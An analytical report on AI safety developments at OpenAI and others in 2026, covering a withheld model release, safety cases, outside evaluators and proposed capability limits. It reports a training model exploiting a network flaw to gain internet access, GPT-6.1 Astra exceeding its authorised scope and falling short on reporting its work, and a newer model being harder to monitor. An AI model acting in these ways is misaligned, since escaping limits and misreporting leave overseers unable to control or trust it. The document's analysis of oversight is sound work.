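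Despite the strengthened controls, a research model in training exploited a network configuration flaw on 20 September and gained limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It later built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Safeguards therefore improved considerably in 2026, often in response to failures. Nobody has measured whether they improved faster than the models' ability to get around them, so the record can't show whether total risk went up or down.

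### The version that OpenAI held back

At least one new model failed its review before release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

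etnet's *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reports that Jain also said the model had gone backwards in two respects, which suggests a comparison with earlier versions, although the word "bar" suggests a fixed standard. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and persisting when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up than earlier models, but apparently more likely to exceed its scope.

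OpenAI can't have required each new model to be at least as good as the last in every respect, because it had released GPT-6 Astra that same month even though Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. It may have set a fixed minimum for staying within scope, which Astra met and its successor did not, or it may have refused to accept any decline on that measure. The reported statements include no score, so outsiders can't tell which.

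The two rules would lead to different decisions later. Suppose a released model oversteps its authority in 2 of every 1,000 tasks and the next version does so in 3. A fixed limit of 5 would allow the new version, while a rule against any decline would block it. If a later version overstepped in only 1 of every 1,000 tasks, the rule against decline would limit every model after it to 1, but the fixed limit would still allow 5.

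If OpenAI applied the second rule, comparison with an earlier model blocked a release instead of excusing one, much as GAMAB would on a railway. The rule would still be incomplete if OpenAI looked only at how often a model oversteps, because a more capable model that oversteps equally often may cause more damage each time.

OpenAI delayed releasing a model even though competition gave it a reason to go ahead. In etnet's *【ＡＩ】彭博經濟研究：OpenAI推遲模型發布，凸顯人工智能安全競爭成本* (2026), Bloomberg analysts argue that delaying or retraining a model costs more when customers can already buy comparable ones. OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after a series of incidents, so concern for its reputation may have influenced the decision to delay, along with the test results.

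The delay lasted about seven weeks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut. OpenAI said the new version did better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. This comparison explains why customers might want the model, but it doesn't show whether the model had to meet the same standard as its predecessor.

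### From comparisons to agreed limits

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company announced the decision on GPT-6.1, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal it could not yet achieve, and was still working on a framework for these practices. By November it had introduced safety cases into its own process, and it acknowledged that such requirements slowed its releases.

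Outsiders will be able to check some of this. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control and that the company put growth before safety. The evaluators' reports could be better evidence on the second allegation than OpenAI's own comparisons between models.

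Anthropic also slowed down, delaying the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

InfoCom also reported on 1 December that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, had proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a limit. The criteria for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, and Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI argued that common standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind competitors, but did not say how anyone would enforce them.

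The proposed measure combines perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

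Altman and Brockman want to adjust the limits as confidence in safety techniques grows and as human abilities develop. Adjusting them for safety techniques would require evidence about safeguards. Adjusting them for human abilities could bring back a moving baseline. If "human abilities" came to include what people can do with the latest AI tools, each new release could raise the limit for the next.
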